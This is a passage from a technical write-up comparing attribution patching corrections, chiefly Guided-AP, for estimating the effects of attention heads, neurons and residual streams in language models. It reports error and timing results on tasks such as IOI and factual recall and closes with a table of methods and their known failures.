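These gains apply to scores that were already good. In a 30-prompt comparison on IOI in Gemma, the total error of plain attribution patching was 1.5% of the total size of the effects. Replacing the largest estimates with exact patching results reduced the error to 1.3%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 0.95%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction made little difference to the top of the ranking. It may help more when a researcher adds up thousands of neuron scores, because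 small errors with the same sign accumulate.

The time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. On IOI, exact patching of the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the average error below 1%, while Guided-AP took 2.1. On subject-verb agreement, exact patching reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

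Zhang and colleagues did not test residual streams or whole MLP outputs, and the method would help little there. A sample of 64 would cover more than a third of the 180 streams in GPT-2 Small on a 15-token prompt, and patching the other 116 as well would eliminate the error.

### Corrections learned from earlier prompts

A second version of Guided-AP estimates how wrong each attention head's score tends to be on a task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each measured head, and added that average to the head's mean score on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the mean scores by 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75% in Qwen3-8B.

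On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same correction increased the error by 52%. The likely cause is that the method patches the heads with the largest estimates first on each prompt, so it often measures a head only on prompts where that head's estimate is unusually large. Suppose a head's estimate is too low by 0.05 on those prompts but by only 0.02 on average. Adding 0.05 makes the average too high by 0.03, which is worse than no correction. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average error.

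A variant that learned from curvature instead of exact patches supports this explanation. It covered every head on every calibration prompt and reduced the error on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about 8%. On factual recall it reduced the error by 46%, less than exact measurements did, because curvature captures only part of the error.

Zhang and colleagues also used the learned errors to decide which heads to patch exactly on new prompts. With 16 exact patches per prompt, this was 29% worse than patching the heads with the largest estimates on IOI in Qwen2.5, and 20% worse on factual recall in Qwen3-8B, even when they spread the computation for learning over 10,000 prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and learned selection was significantly better in none. Learned corrections are therefore worth considering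 only for long analyses of one task, after testing them on prompts whose exact effects are known.

### Comparing the methods

The table gives the number of passes needed for one pair of prompts, except in the last row. "Whole streams" shows whether anyone has published a comparison with exact effects for whole residual streams.

| Method | Compute | Sites tested | Whole streams? | Known failures |
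|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | One forward pass per site | All | Exact by definition | Too slow for all neurons, or for all streams on long prompts |
| Integrated gradients, one site at a time | One forward and one backward pass per point, per site | Heads, neurons, autoencoder features | No | Slower than exact patching; more points did not reduce the error on IOI in Pythia-410M |
| EAP-IG | One forward and one backward pass per mixture, for all sites | Edges | No | Mixes in interactions with other sites; less faithful IOI circuits than exact patching |
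| Curvature correction, one step | Two backward passes, for all sites jointly or for each site | Heads, neurons, MLP outputs, features, streams | Yes, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M | Doubled the error on IOI in Pythia-410M; joint version mixes in interactions |
| Curvature correction, *K* steps | 2*K* backward passes | Heads, neurons, edges | No | Little improvement on factual recall; can be slower than exact patching |
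| Relevance patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Streams, attention and MLP outputs, features | Yes, in eight models | Size of scores untested; correlation of 0.549 for streams in Qwen2-7B |
| GIM | About the same as attribution patching | Edges, input tokens, heads, neurons | No | Larger errors on the most important heads in 12 of 13 tests |
| Guided-AP, one prompt | Attribution patching plus 256 exact patches per layer | Neurons | No | Missed a 1% error target on factual recall |
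| Guided-AP, many prompts | 1,600 exact patches before the analysis starts | Heads | No | Increased the error of IOI averages in Qwen2.5 by 52% |
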